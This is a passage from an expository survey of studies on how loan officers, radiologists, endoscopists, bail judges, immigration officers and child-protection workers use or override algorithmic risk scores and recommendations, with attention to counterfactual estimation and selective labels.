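Records from lenders and hospitals lack information that random assignment would provide. If a loan officer lends to someone the model would have refused, the file shows how that loan turned out, but not what the company would have earned by following the model. Researchers have to estimate that figure, and their conclusions can change with the estimate.

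### A lender that brought its loan officers back

Loan officers at a small-business lender in the Chinese province of Zhejiang made the lending decisions from 2016 to 2020. An AI model then decided every application on its own until mid-2023, when the company gave the final decision back to officers, who now see the AI's recommendation before deciding.

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) give two reasons for the return in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*. Regulators had capped the company's interest rates at 24%, so the model could no longer offset a borrower's risk with a higher rate. Competition was also pushing the company to lend to a wider range of small businesses, for which soft information probably matters more.

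The model uses over 20,000 variables to recommend whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. It suggests terms even when it recommends against lending. The company then randomly assigns the application to a loan officer, who meets online for about half an hour with the applicant and the employee who took the application. The officer decides and must record the reasons.

The researchers analysed 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The AI had recommended refusing 61% of them. Officers lent an average of 162,000 yuan, compared with the 127,000 the AI suggested. They charged 14.5% interest instead of 18.2%, and gave borrowers 25 months to repay instead of 17.

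#### Actual and hypothetical profit

To find out whether these changes paid off, Chen and colleagues compared the profit on each loan with an estimate of what the AI's terms would have earned. They defined the officer's contribution as

(actual profit − hypothetical profit) / amount borrowed.

In one example, the AI recommended a credit limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8% interest. The officer allowed 200,000 at 13.8%, and the customer borrowed 100,000, which earned the company 5,933 yuan. The AI's limit was half as high, so the researchers assumed the customer would have borrowed half as much. At the AI's rate, those 50,000 yuan would have earned 3,491. The officer therefore contributed the difference of 2,442 yuan, or 2.4% of the amount borrowed.

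Average profit was 13,153 yuan per loan under the officers' decisions and 12,109 under the AI's recommendations, a gain of 1,044 yuan (about $145). The gain averaged only 0.21% of the amount borrowed. It varied widely across loans, with a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, and officers reduced the profit on about 43% of them. The calculation counts only what borrowers receive and repay, so the gain would have to cover the officers' wages.

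The result in this example also depends on the assumptions. The officer's terms earned more in total only because the loan was twice as large. The AI's terms earned more per yuan lent (7.0% against 5.9%), so if the company could have lent the other 50,000 yuan to a similar customer on the AI's terms, it would have earned more by following the AI.

For applicants the AI would have refused, Chen and colleagues assumed the company would have lent the money to others at the previous month's average rate. They also assumed the AI's choices would have led to the same defaults as the officers'. This leaves out any loss the AI would have avoided by refusing a bad borrower. Such losses are rare at this company, which nearly always recovers at least the money it lent. China has no personal bankruptcy, and the company may pressure debtors by contacting their relatives.

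Selective labels are less of a problem here than in most lending studies. Privacy law stops the company from keeping rejected applications, but the company says its officers rarely refuse anyone the AI has approved, so the missing cases are mostly ones that both would have refused. The study can show only that officers and the AI together did better than the AI alone. Synergy also requires them to do better than officers alone, and the study has no group in which officers decided without the AI.

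#### When the officers' changes paid off

Officers' written reasons gave the researchers an unusually direct measure of soft information. Three assistants sorted 2,000 comments by topic, and the researchers trained a language model on these to sort the rest. One comment, for example, gave the same kind of fact as the roadworks outside the bakery: a borrower's debts had grown because of building work on the family home, which was now finished.

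The table shows how much the officers' contribution differs between loans with and without each feature. The differences are in percentage points of the amount borrowed, so they can be compared with the average contribution of 0.21.

| Feature of the loan | Share of loans | Difference in officer's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Comment mentions family support | 13% | +0.46 |
| Comment explains a lawsuit or odd cash flow | 15% | +0.44 |
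| Comment discusses business prospects | 14% | +0.22 |
| Existing client or acquaintance referred the borrower | 34% | +0.22 |
| Officer and borrower come from the same province | 5% | −1.00 |
| Officer has approved fewer loans than colleagues | 41% | −0.70 |
| Borrower also has loans elsewhere | 38% | −1.47 |
| Officer asks for documents the AI has already processed | 18% | −0.48 |
| Approval at a peak hour | 26% | −0.23 |
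| Approval just before or after a holiday | 5% | −0.38 |

Officers did worse on loans to borrowers from their own home province, which suggests favouritism rather than better knowledge of the borrower. The company deliberately pressured officers to keep up with colleagues by showing everyone's approvals in real time on a large screen in the meeting room.

Chen and colleagues read the rows on other loans and repeated documents as signs of algorithm aversion. They argue that the AI is better at complicated cases, so an officer who changes the AI's terms for a borrower with several debts probably distrusts it. One officer told them that people with more than ten years of experience had "better judgement than the model". But officers may find these cases harder even if they trust the AI as much as usual, and someone who asks to see a bank statement again may have noticed something wrong. The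 evidence for fatigue is similarly indirect, because peak and quiet hours differ in more ways than how tired people are.

The table's results also depend partly on the assumption about borrowing. When the researchers assumed instead that customers would borrow the same amount whatever their limit, up to the limit the AI recommended, all three measures of conflicting incentives still mattered, but only two of the five measures of soft information and one of the four measures of distrust and fatigue did. The researchers consider this assumption unrealistic, since customers with higher limits do borrow more.

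#### A change in how the company judged its staff

Until July 2024 the company had no formal rule linking officers' evaluations to how their loans performed. It then began giving equal weight to the number of loans an officer approved and the default rate on the loans approved in the previous twelve months.

After the change, comments about business prospects and family support were associated with larger gains. Shared origins no longer clearly reduced officers' contribution, and neither did applications from remote areas, where officers seldom visit the staff who collect the information. But officers who had fallen behind their colleagues did even worse than before, as did those who showed signs of distrust. Peak hours and holidays, which had made no clear difference in the first half of the year, now reduced officers' contribution.

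One explanation is that officers who would be held accountable for defaults examined each case more closely. This would make good use of what they learned in interviews, but it would also tire them and give them more reasons to depart from the AI. The records cannot confirm this explanation because, at about the same time, the company separated the loan department from the department that finds customers, and that change could also have made officers less eager to approve loans.

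### Why machines beat underwriters elsewhere

In two other lending studies, machines did clearly better than people. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) makes an unusually clean comparison, because the large American car lender it studies had randomly assigned applications to its new automated system or to human underwriters. According to the team's 2021 slides, about two million applications led to some 140,000 loans. The machine's loans were 10.2% more profitable and 6.8% less likely to default. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, and the gap came mainly from risky and complex ones.

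Part of the gap arose because underwriters were trying to win loans. Car dealers send an application to several lenders, which bid for the loan, so underwriters had a reason to offer low rates. This lender required a higher rate and special approval for risky borrowers whose loan exceeded 125% of the car's value. Underwriters could still make attractive offers just below that limit, and the loans they approved there were riskier and cheaper than the machine's. Within three years, the default rate on loans just below the limit was 8 percentage points lower for the machine's loans than for the underwriters'.

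Underwriters also had a cruder tool for setting rates than the machine did. Jansen and colleagues explain in their online appendix that the lender's guidelines sorted borrowers into tiers and set one rate for each tier, while the machine calculated risk with an equation. Some of the machine's advantage may therefore come from finer pricing, which the lender could also have given its underwriters. About two fifths of the loans were still running when the data ended, so the researchers had to estimate the final profit on these, but the result was much the same for the loans that had already finished.

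In *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions*, Liu (2020) studied more than 30,000 loans from another Chinese small-business lender, which used no algorithm to rate borrowers between 2011 and 2015. All borrowers paid about the same interest rate, so loan officers mainly decided how much to lend. Liu trained a model to predict repayment from the facts on file, then reassigned each month's loan sizes so that the borrowers with better predictions got the larger loans. On loans not used in training, Liu estimated that this would have raised profit by at least 38%.

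These officers' bonuses depended on the revenue from their loans, so conflicting incentives probably explain less here. The officers seem to have had trouble using the file. In the model, 147 variables helped to predict repayment, but each officer's decisions reflected only 25 to 56. Officers also overreacted to striking bad news, such as a large fall in cash flow, and lent those borrowers too little. But they also gathered more soft information in those cases, for instance by phoning to ask what had happened. The part of their decisions that the file could not explain predicted how loans turned out, so the officers had learned something useful.

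These findings are consistent with Chen and colleagues' because the comparisons differ. The car underwriters and Liu's officers worked without a machine's recommendation, whereas the officers in Zhejiang began with one. An officer who is worse than a model at weighing a hundred facts can still improve the model's answer by adding another fact. The Zhejiang officers also met every applicant, while Liu's officers made phone calls in only about half of cases. Costello and colleagues' trade-credit trial, in which lenders could adjust a recommended limit with a slider, also supports the idea that people help most when they add to a model's answer.

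### What happened when the pandemic began

A model trained in normal times may fail when conditions change. Khoei (2025), in *When Models Fail*, tested this on American car loans made before and after the COVID-19 pandemic began. Two lenders, Nissan Finance and Volkswagen Financial Services, approved noticeably more loans automatically once a borrower's credit score passed certain cut-offs. A borrower who scored 721 was much like one who scored 719, but was more likely to get an automated decision. Khoei used these jumps in automation as a substitute for random assignment.

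Before the pandemic, automated and human decisions led to similar default rates near the cut-offs. This agrees with the car-loan experiment, in which the machine had little advantage with good borrowers. After the pandemic began, Khoei estimates that automated loans were 3.6 percentage points more likely to default within a year and 14.3 points more likely to default within three.

These estimates are hard to take literally, since only 2.7% of loans in the sample defaulted within three years. Passing a cut-off raised the share of automated loans by only about 8 percentage points, and the estimates come from dividing a tiny difference in defaults by that small difference in automation, which magnifies any error. The direction of the result is more credible than its size. A wider comparison supports that direction, since lenders that relied entirely on automation also did worse during the pandemic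 than those that used both methods.

Human underwriters made smaller and shorter loans relative to the automated system during this period. Khoei suggests that the underwriters considered lay-offs in the borrower's industry and distrusted credit scores that looked too good because lenders had let people postpone payments, but the loan records do not include their reasons. The lenders also charged relatively higher rates on automated loans, which may have caused some defaults.

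### Separating a manager's judgement from a scorecard

A bank can learn from overrides only if it keeps the model's rating as well as the final one. The European rules on recording overrides are meant to ensure that banks keep both. *Managers versus Machines* (Harding and Vasconcelos, 2022) uses such records from a large American bank, covering 37,449 ratings of 4,414 companies between 2010 and 2018.

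The bank's scorecard rated each company from 1 (safest) to 15. A manager then reviewed the file and set the final rating. Bankers call a change to the scorecard's rating "notching". If a manager changes a 6 to an 8, the manager's judgement accounts for two notches. Managers moved ratings towards higher risk more often than towards lower risk, and some changes were as large as from 7 to 13.

Harding and Vasconcelos then trained machine-learning models that matched the managers' final ratings more than 95% of the time. The models relied mostly on financial figures and less on judgements such as the quality of a company's management. Most of what the managers did therefore followed patterns that the bank could have written into its scorecard. The managers' changes varied between managers and industries, and became smaller over time.

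This method separates the two parts of a rating but does not show whether the managers' part was any good. The researchers deliberately did not address that question, partly because the data contained only 359 defaults. A model that copies managers will also copy their mistakes. The separation is also incomplete, because managers could change some inputs before the scorecard ran, for example by putting their own value on a company's property. The bank's data did not include those changes, so the "algorithmic" rating already contained some human judgement. A bank that wants a clean comparison would have to save the original inputs, the score they produce, the manager's rating and the eventual outcome.

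Without a scorecard to subtract, Liu estimated how much each officer would normally have lent given the recorded facts. The difference between the actual loan and this estimate is a rougher measure of private information, since it also includes whims and errors, but a lender can calculate it from old files.

### German radiologists who could choose the AI

Hospitals can also compare cases with and without a model in ordinary practice. The PRAIM study covered 463,094 women at 12 German screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023, more than four times as many as the Swedish MASAI trial. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues published it in 2025 as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*.

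The study kept Germany's usual double reading. The AI labelled some scans as clearly normal. If a radiologist was about to pass a scan that the AI had rated highly suspicious, the AI showed a warning and marked the suspicious area. Each of the 119 radiologists could choose whether to use the AI, and for 260,739 women at least one reader used it.

Radiologists using the AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, an estimated increase of 17.6% (plausible range 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with the AI and 38.3 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. About 18% of the women recalled in the AI group had cancer, compared with 15% in the other group.

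These figures are harder to interpret because the radiologists chose when to use the AI. Suppose 1,000 women attend and six have cancer. A radiologist turns on the AI for the 500 scans that look unusual, which include five of the cancers, and every cancer is found. The detection rate will be 10 per 1,000 with the AI and 2 per 1,000 without it, even if the AI made no difference.

Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for which radiologists had read a scan and for the AI's own assessment, which was available for both groups. This should remove much of the problem, but not all. If a radiologist noticed something the AI had missed and then turned the AI on for a second opinion, that cancer would still count in the AI's favour. The radiologists also chose when to use the AI, so a hospital that made it compulsory might get a different result. The researchers did not yet have figures on interval cancers,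 MASAI's main measure.

The similar rise in detection in MASAI makes it more likely that the AI caused at least part of the increase in Germany. PRAIM adds evidence that the benefit can hold across many clinics where radiologists work in their own way.

### Polish colonoscopies without the AI

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how well doctors do when AI is switched off again. Most studies measure how well people do with a model. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the large bowel for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. AI can highlight possible growths on the screen.

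Four Polish centres introduced such a tool at the end of 2021 as part of a trial, and from then on the date of a patient's examination determined whether the doctor used it. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool's introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

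| Examinations | Number | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (plausible range 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the fall. The researchers suggested that doctors who get used to the tool may become less attentive without it.

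But the study compares two periods, and other things changed between them. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies had nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may look less carefully, with or without AI.

The third row of the table partly supports this objection. Doctors who used the AI also found adenomas less often than they had before it was introduced, although the difference could be chance. If the only change had been that doctors relied on the AI, their results with it should have been better. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients could have lowered detection rates both with and without the AI. The AI may still have done some harm, since doctors could have searched less actively even while it was on.

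Three months is also a short time in which to lose a skill built up over thousands of procedures. The doctors may instead have lost a habit of attention that would return after a few weeks without the tool, but the study did not follow them long enough to tell. The Kenyan clinicians, by contrast, seemed to learn from the alerts, perhaps because Penda's tool commented on plans they had already written. The colonoscopy tool pointed to growths while the doctor was still searching, which may have left doctors with less practice at finding growths themselves.

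To separate the effects of lost skill from those of workload, a hospital could randomly assign some doctors to use AI for several months and others to work without it, then have both groups work without it under the same conditions.

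## Records of overrides in courts, immigration detention and child protection

Court files show what released defendants did before trial, but not what detained defendants would have done if released. A lender's files have the same gap for rejected applicants. In courts, however, chance often determines which judge hears a case, and researchers can use this to estimate much of the missing information.

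### What detained defendants would have done

Suppose a model recommends releasing 1,000 defendants before trial, and the judge releases 900 and detains 100. Of the 900, 117 (13%) miss a hearing or commit a new crime, which researchers call pretrial misconduct. If the judge had followed every recommendation, the total would have been between 117 and 217, depending on how many of the other 100 committed misconduct. Her overrides were wise if many of them would have, but if few would have, she jailed people for little benefit. Nobody can observe that number, because people in jail have no chance to skip a hearing.

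This is the selective labels problem. The judge may have detained the 100 because of something the scores leave out, such as a threat to a witness. Assuming that they would have behaved like released defendants with the same scores ignores this private information, which might justify an override.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, faced this problem with 37,855 bail cases from a large city in the mid-Atlantic region of the United States. They assumed first that no detained defendant would have misbehaved, then that all of them would have. The share of the city's 62 judges who seemed to do worse than the algorithm ranged from 0% to 98%, too wide a range to show how many actually did.

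They made more progress by using the court's rota. The court sits day and night, and judges take turns, so a defendant's judge depends mainly on when and where the police arrested him. Judges who work comparable shifts therefore see similar defendants on average.

In the example, suppose a second judge receives 1,000 similar defendants and releases them all, and 140 commit misconduct. If the first judge had also released all 1,000 of her defendants, about 140 would have committed misconduct. The people she did release account for 117 of those cases, so the 100 she detained would have accounted for about 23. That is a rate of 23%, compared with 13% among those she released, so she chose well. If only 125 of the second judge's defendants had committed misconduct, the estimate for the 100 detainees would be about eight, and the first judge would have jailed people who were safer than those she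 let go.

Often no judge releases everyone, so the researchers have to estimate the misconduct rate at full release by extending the trend across judges. If judges who release 80%, 90% and 95% of similar defendants see misconduct rates of 12%, 13% and 13.5%, a straight line through these points reaches 14% at full release. In the city's data, some judges released nearly everyone in the lower-risk groups, so the researchers had to extend the line only slightly for those groups.

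The method fails if judges can pick their cases or if the trend curves beyond the most lenient judge. Angelova and colleagues found that, within a shift, defendants' recorded characteristics did not depend on which judge they were assigned. Allowing for a curved trend lowered their estimate of misconduct under full release from 14.7% to 13.5% but did not change their main conclusions.

The method also works only if judges are pursuing the goal that the researchers measure. Bail suits it better than lending because the law in this city allows bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, while a loan officer may accept a risky borrower to win business.

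### How the city's judges compared with the algorithm

The city's algorithm adds up points for a defendant's age, criminal record and current charges. It produces two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommends detention only if the score for a new arrest is 6, which happens in about 16% of cases. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

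Some of those overrides may show only that a judge is more lenient than the tool's designers. A judge who wants to detain 10% of defendants instead of 16% will override the tool even if she agrees with it about who is most dangerous. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate:

effect of discretion = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate.

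Suppose a judge releases 84.5% of defendants, and 16% of those released commit misconduct. The researchers estimate that the rate would have been 13.8% if she had released the 84.5% with the lowest scores. By this estimate, her discretion added 2.2 percentage points to the misconduct rate. This measure combines all of a judge's departures from the algorithm's ranking, so a judge with a poor result may still have made many good overrides.

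By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. The abstract of the journal version gives the same figure. On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, though the estimate is imprecise (standard error 14 points).

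Judges may have done worse than chance, because the defendants they detained may have been safer on average than those they released. Of every 1,000 defendants, judges released about 830, and 15.9% of these, or 132 people, committed misconduct. By the main estimate, releasing all 1,000 would have led to about 147 cases. The 170 detained defendants would therefore have accounted for only 15, a rate of 9%. But the estimate of 147 could be off by about 20 in either direction, and at 167 the detained defendants would have been slightly riskier than the released ones.

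The comparison with the algorithm is more robust: it held when the researchers counted only missed hearings, new arrests or violent crimes, and when they weighted each offence by its cost to society. At least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm in every group of defendants the researchers examined. A more sophisticated machine-learning model outperformed 95% of judges. Following the city's own algorithm at the judges' existing release rates would have prevented about 300 offences a year.

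Under Meehl's rule for claims of a "broken leg", most of these judges would lose the right to override because of their poor record.

### What distinguishes the better judges

The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, so a person with a model can beat the model alone even at a task where most people do worse. The results for any one judge are too noisy to identify these judges with confidence. To study what sets good judges apart, the researchers compared judges who had at least a 90% probability of being worse than the algorithm with all the others. The better group therefore includes some judges who may be no better than the algorithm. Even so, this group lowered misconduct by 1.5 percentage points compared with the algorithm, while the weaker group raised it by 3.5.

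A judge who appeared one point worse than the algorithm in the first half of her cases was on average about 0.7 points worse in the second half, so luck does not explain the difference.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants with similar scores and records. Experience, politics and a law degree made no clear difference. Only a background in police work did, with former officers about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

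To find out what the better judges did differently, Angelova and colleagues trained one model to imitate their decisions and another to imitate the weaker judges' decisions, using the same facts the algorithm had. The two models performed almost identically, and both did slightly worse than the algorithm. The better judges did better than the model that imitated them, so they must have known something useful that the recorded facts left out. The weaker judges did worse than their model, so a court could have improved their decisions by using the model's instead.

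The weaker judges also had private information, but used it badly. They were harsher than the better judges towards defendants with no telephone number or an address in another state, although neither fact is a strong predictor of risk. They were more lenient when a court officer had noted a warning sign, such as a threat to the community, which does predict misconduct. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, those in the better group reported giving less weight to race and more to mental health, drug problems and a defendant's finances.

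Weaker judges were also about 10 percentage points more likely to set money bail, which makes release depend partly on whether the defendant can pay. A dangerous defendant with savings can then go home while a harmless one without savings stays in jail. Better judges more often ordered supervision or treatment for addiction, so some of their advantage may come from helping defendants behave well rather than predicting who will.

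After judges heard a case in which a released defendant was accused of a serious violent crime, their release rate fell by an average of 5.4 percentage points over their next four shifts. A different judge had usually made the original release decision, and the case gave them almost no information about the next defendants. The drop was clear only among the weaker judges. The release rate fell by 10 percentage points for non-white defendants and by less than one point for white defendants.

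Angelova and colleagues interpret this as an overreaction to a vivid event. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, suggests that a recent scandal may instead make judges more afraid of blame for a lenient decision. The two explanations call for different remedies, because training might correct a judge's estimate of risk but would not protect her from criticism in the press.

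### What a recommendation adds to a prediction

When a tool's recommendation changes from release to detention, the risk score usually changes too, so it is hard to tell which one the judge is responding to. Albright separated the two effects using a law that Kentucky introduced in June 2011.

Kentucky already used a points system that classed defendants as low, moderate or high risk. A court officer described each case to a judge by phone, and could mention the risk level but not the exact score. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reports that a pending case counted for seven points. A missed hearing, an earlier conviction for a minor offence and a history of drug or alcohol abuse counted for two each. A man with all four had 13 points, the highest moderate score. An earlier conviction for a serious crime would have added one point and made him high risk.

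The new law recommended release without money bail ("lenient bail") for everyone at low or moderate risk. It gave no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change how officers calculated the score. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

Albright compared defendants who scored 13 with those who scored 14, on either side of the border between moderate and high risk. Being rated moderate rather than high risk raised the chance of lenient bail by 6.5 percentage points before the law and by 12.7 percentage points afterwards. The difference of 6.2 percentage points estimates the recommendation's effect. Since 16% of defendants who scored 14 got lenient bail, this is a relative increase of nearly 40%.

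The law also required officers to mention the risk level, which had previously been optional, so some judges may have changed their decisions because they were hearing it for the first time. Albright measured this at the border between low and moderate risk, where the level changes but the recommendation stays the same. The effect of the level there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it, which suggests that judges had already used the level in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the other 20% or so, Albright estimated the effect of the recommendation at 4.6 to 6.2 points, or 30% to 40%.

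A simpler check is to look at people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors. Judges hardly need a tool to see that these people are low risk, yet their chance of lenient bail rose from 66% to about 81%.

Albright's explanation, as in McLaughlin and Spiess's model, is that judges want to avoid blame. A judge who follows the recommendation can point to the legislature if a released defendant commits a crime. Albright also mentions a Milwaukee district attorney who faced calls for his removal over low bail for a man who later killed. Critics complained that the bail had not matched the risk assessment.

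The results fit this explanation but do not prove it, because the court's data contain no measure of blame. Judges may also have wanted to respect the legislature's wishes, or to avoid the small effort of giving a reason. The study also does not show whether they made better or worse decisions, because it measured leniency and not misconduct. The legislature had set the limit at 14 points as a matter of policy, whereas a limit that matched judges' earlier practice would have been about four.

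#### Unequal use of the same advice

In an earlier version of the study (2024), which estimated the effect at 50%, Albright also compared defendants by race. Black defendants gained less from the recommendation than white defendants with the same risk scores, so the gap between them widened. This was mainly because judges who saw more Black defendants followed the recommendation less often. The 2025 version does not include this analysis.

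A gap can widen in this way even if every judge treats both races alike. Suppose two judges each give lenient bail to 30% of defendants. After a new recommendation, the first judge raises this to 50% and the second to 35%. If 80% of white defendants come before the first judge and 80% of Black defendants before the second, the rate rises to 47% for white defendants and 38% for Black defendants. The two rates were equal before the recommendation and now differ by nine points. Checking each judge separately would not reveal this gap, so a court that introduces a recommendation has to compare results across the whole state.

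### Immigration officers and sentencing judges

The Kentucky recommendation made judges more lenient. Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, studied a change in the opposite direction at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), whose officers decide whether to detain people they arrest. ICE's tool could recommend detention, release or referral to a supervisor. On 5 June 2017 the agency removed the release option and made the tool refer far fewer cases to supervisors. From then on, the tool recommended detention in more than 90% of cases.

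Hausman compared decisions shortly before and after the tool stopped recommending release for anyone. The share of people whom ICE released, with or without a bond, fell from about 10% to about 5%. If officers had been using the tool as only one source of information, they should have overridden it much more often after the change. They did so only slightly more often, and supervisors cancelled more of those overrides.

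The agency changed the tool's flight-risk scores at the same time, so Hausman could not isolate the effect of the missing recommendation, which Albright was able to do in Kentucky. The ICE data also lack the demographic details needed to tell whether some groups lost more than others. But both studies found that officials' decisions changed substantially when the advice changed. At ICE, a software change produced a new detention policy with little public notice.

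Hausman also compares how often officials reject recommendations in different settings. The sentencing figures come from *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac's study of judges in Virginia, where a tool recommends whether to divert an offender from prison to a milder punishment.

| Officials | Rejected lenient recommendations | Rejected harsh recommendations |
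|---|---|---|
| Bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city | 12% | 54% |
| Sentencing judges in Virginia | 57% | 27% |
| ICE officers before June 2017 | Well over half | Almost never |

The ICE officers rejected most of the tool's recommendations to release, but followed its recommendations when they matched what their agency seemed to want. Automation bias does not explain this well, because it would make people follow wrong advice whether the tool recommended release or detention. Hausman suggests that the officers' lack of independence explains the pattern, since they answer to supervisors in a way that judges do not.

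The Virginia judges' overrides are harder to evaluate than those of bail judges. Angelova and colleagues note that the law allows a sentencing judge to pursue several aims, while the tools' predictions often relate to only one of them. A 19-year-old may be more likely to reoffend than a 50-year-old man, but a judge may also consider him less to blame. If she rejects a recommendation of prison for that reason, a later offence does not prove her wrong. A more troubling possibility is that judges treat white defendants more leniently than Black defendants with the same score, and Albright cites Stevenson and Doleac for evidence of this.

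### When the Allegheny scores were wrong

The evidence from child protection screeners in Allegheny County is more favourable to human judgement. De-Arteaga and colleagues could study these screeners because a technical fault had caused the tool to show them some wrong scores. The researchers knew both the score each screener saw and the score the tool should have shown.

Screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even in cases where they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. For example, if two families both appeared with a score of 17, screeners were less likely to investigate a family that should have had a 9 than one whose score was correct.

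This test avoids selective labels because it compares decisions with a correct score rather than with what later happened to the child. For the same reason, it cannot show whether the screeners kept children safe. The screeners also faced a different task from the bail judges. A screener with a family's records in front of her may notice that a high score does not fit a nearly empty file. The bail judges' scores were calculated correctly, so the judges could improve on the algorithm only by using information it lacked. A person who is good at spotting miscalculated scores may still reduce accuracy by overriding correct ones.

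Cheng and colleagues found that, at the same hotline, following the scores alone would have produced a wider gap between the investigation rates of Black and white children than the screeners' decisions did. In Kentucky, by contrast, judges' uneven use of the advice widened a gap.

A narrower gap is not always an improvement, however. Suppose that following the scores would mean investigating 55 of 100 Black children and 40 of 100 white children, but screeners investigate 48 and 42. If the seven Black children they leave alone are safe, their families have been spared a needless investigation, but if some are in danger, the screeners have narrowed the gap partly by failing to investigate children who needed help.

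Selective labels make it hard to tell whether an override was right. The tool predicts removal from home, which is less likely if nobody visits the family, so a decision to drop a call can look right in the county's records even when it was wrong. Hospital records, which Grimon and Mills used in their Colorado trial, would be a better check.

### Why screeners and judges may differ

No study has given screeners and judges the same test, so any explanation of the difference is partly guesswork. But the working conditions in these studies suggest some reasons.

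Bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city had little chance to learn anything the algorithm had missed. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video and lasted less than five minutes. They rarely asked the defendant a question, and the prosecutor was almost never there. The report did include some information the algorithm lacked, such as an address, a description of the charge and an officer's remarks. A child protection hotline screener, by contrast, hears about a new event from someone who may have seen it, and can compare the account with the family's history. Like the loan officer who knows about the roadworks outside the bakery, she is more likely than the judges to know something useful that the algorithm doesn't.

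Judges also get misleading feedback. As McKay explains, a judge can see her mistake when she releases someone who then commits a crime, but never when she detains someone who would have behaved well. Over a career, she may become stricter without becoming more accurate. Screeners have a similar problem, because a tragedy after a call they screened out gets far more attention than an investigation that found nothing. But they can at least learn from investigators' reports when they were too cautious, if the county passes the reports on. Angelova and colleagues recommend that courts regularly tell judges what kinds of defendants went on to commit misconduct. This feedback would cover only released defendants, so judges would also need estimates of how the people they detained would have behaved. The rota method can provide these for a court as a whole.

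Bail judges decide alone, whereas an Allegheny screener needs a supervisor's agreement for some overrides, and the Colorado teams discussed each family together. Having to explain an override to a colleague might stop someone from relying on a missing telephone number as a reason for one. But ICE officers also had supervisors, who mostly pushed decisions back towards detention, so a second opinion can improve overrides only if the second person is free to agree with them.

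Accountability can encourage or discourage overrides. In Kentucky, the recommendation seems to have protected judges from blame for releasing people they might otherwise have held. At ICE, an officer who wanted to release someone had to go against both the tool and the agency. An Allegheny screener may find it easier to say that a score looks wrong, because the county treats overrides as a normal part of the job. An institution that wants staff to catch a model's mistakes therefore has to decide how it will treat those who override it for a good reason and turn out to be wrong.

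Allegheny County could test whether its screeners are better than the judges. If calls go to whoever is on duty, researchers could compare strict and lenient screeners who received similar calls, as Angelova and colleagues did with judges, and use hospital records to measure harm. They would need to allow for the chance that an investigation itself protects a child. They would also need many years of calls, because serious injuries are much rarer than missed court hearings.

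## Staff accounts and inquiries into failures

Court and agency files can show that an official departed from a score, but rarely what she thought of the score. To find out, researchers have recorded staff at work or interviewed them afterwards.

### How child-protection teams talked about a score

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyses transcripts of meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers decide which reports of maltreatment the county should investigate. The county was running its own randomised trial of a tool much like the one Grimon and Mills studied. It filmed 52 meetings but properly saved only 41 of the recordings, which cover 207 reports. The teams could see a risk score for only some of these reports.

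The tool used 460 items from old child-welfare and benefits records. Like the one in Grimon and Mills's trial, it rated the risk of removal from home on a scale of 1 to 20 and did not use the new report. Workers had three hours of training. The county told them to discuss each report and reach an initial view before opening the score. They spent about 12 minutes on each report.

When the score agreed with the team's view, workers said it "makes sense" and moved on. The researchers never saw a team question such a score.

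Workers mostly ignored scores in the middle of the range. One team that could not decide whether to investigate opened the score, found an 8 and read it as equally inconclusive. Another worker called a 12 "a very neutral number". But an 8 indicated a low risk, since children with scores below 9 had less than a 5% chance of removal, compared with 35% for those with a score of 20. The screen also showed these percentages, but workers discussed only the score. The county might have avoided the confusion by showing only the percentage.

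When a high or low score conflicted with the team's judgment, workers usually looked for a fault in the tool instead of reconsidering. They often said it relied too heavily on the past. One team dropped a report despite a score of 19 because the county had already investigated the old concerns about the family. Workers also suspected that the tool gave too much weight to a parent's drinking, and pointed out that it had no information about a new step-parent or how far to trust the caller.

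Some of these explanations were sound. For example, the tool had no data showing that a recent divorce had led a parent to drink. Others were guesses. Workers sometimes attributed a high score to a parent's criminal record, which the tool did not use.

The researchers found only two cases in which a score changed the decision. In one, a team had decided to drop an allegation of physical abuse, but looked again at the child's cuts after seeing a score of 16. In the other, the score was 20, and the team alerted colleagues who were already dealing with the family. Both decisions became more cautious. Eiermann and colleagues cite suggestive evidence of the same tendency in the full trial, where teams with scores investigated slightly more of the high-risk reports but dropped no more of the low-risk ones.

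#### What talk can reveal

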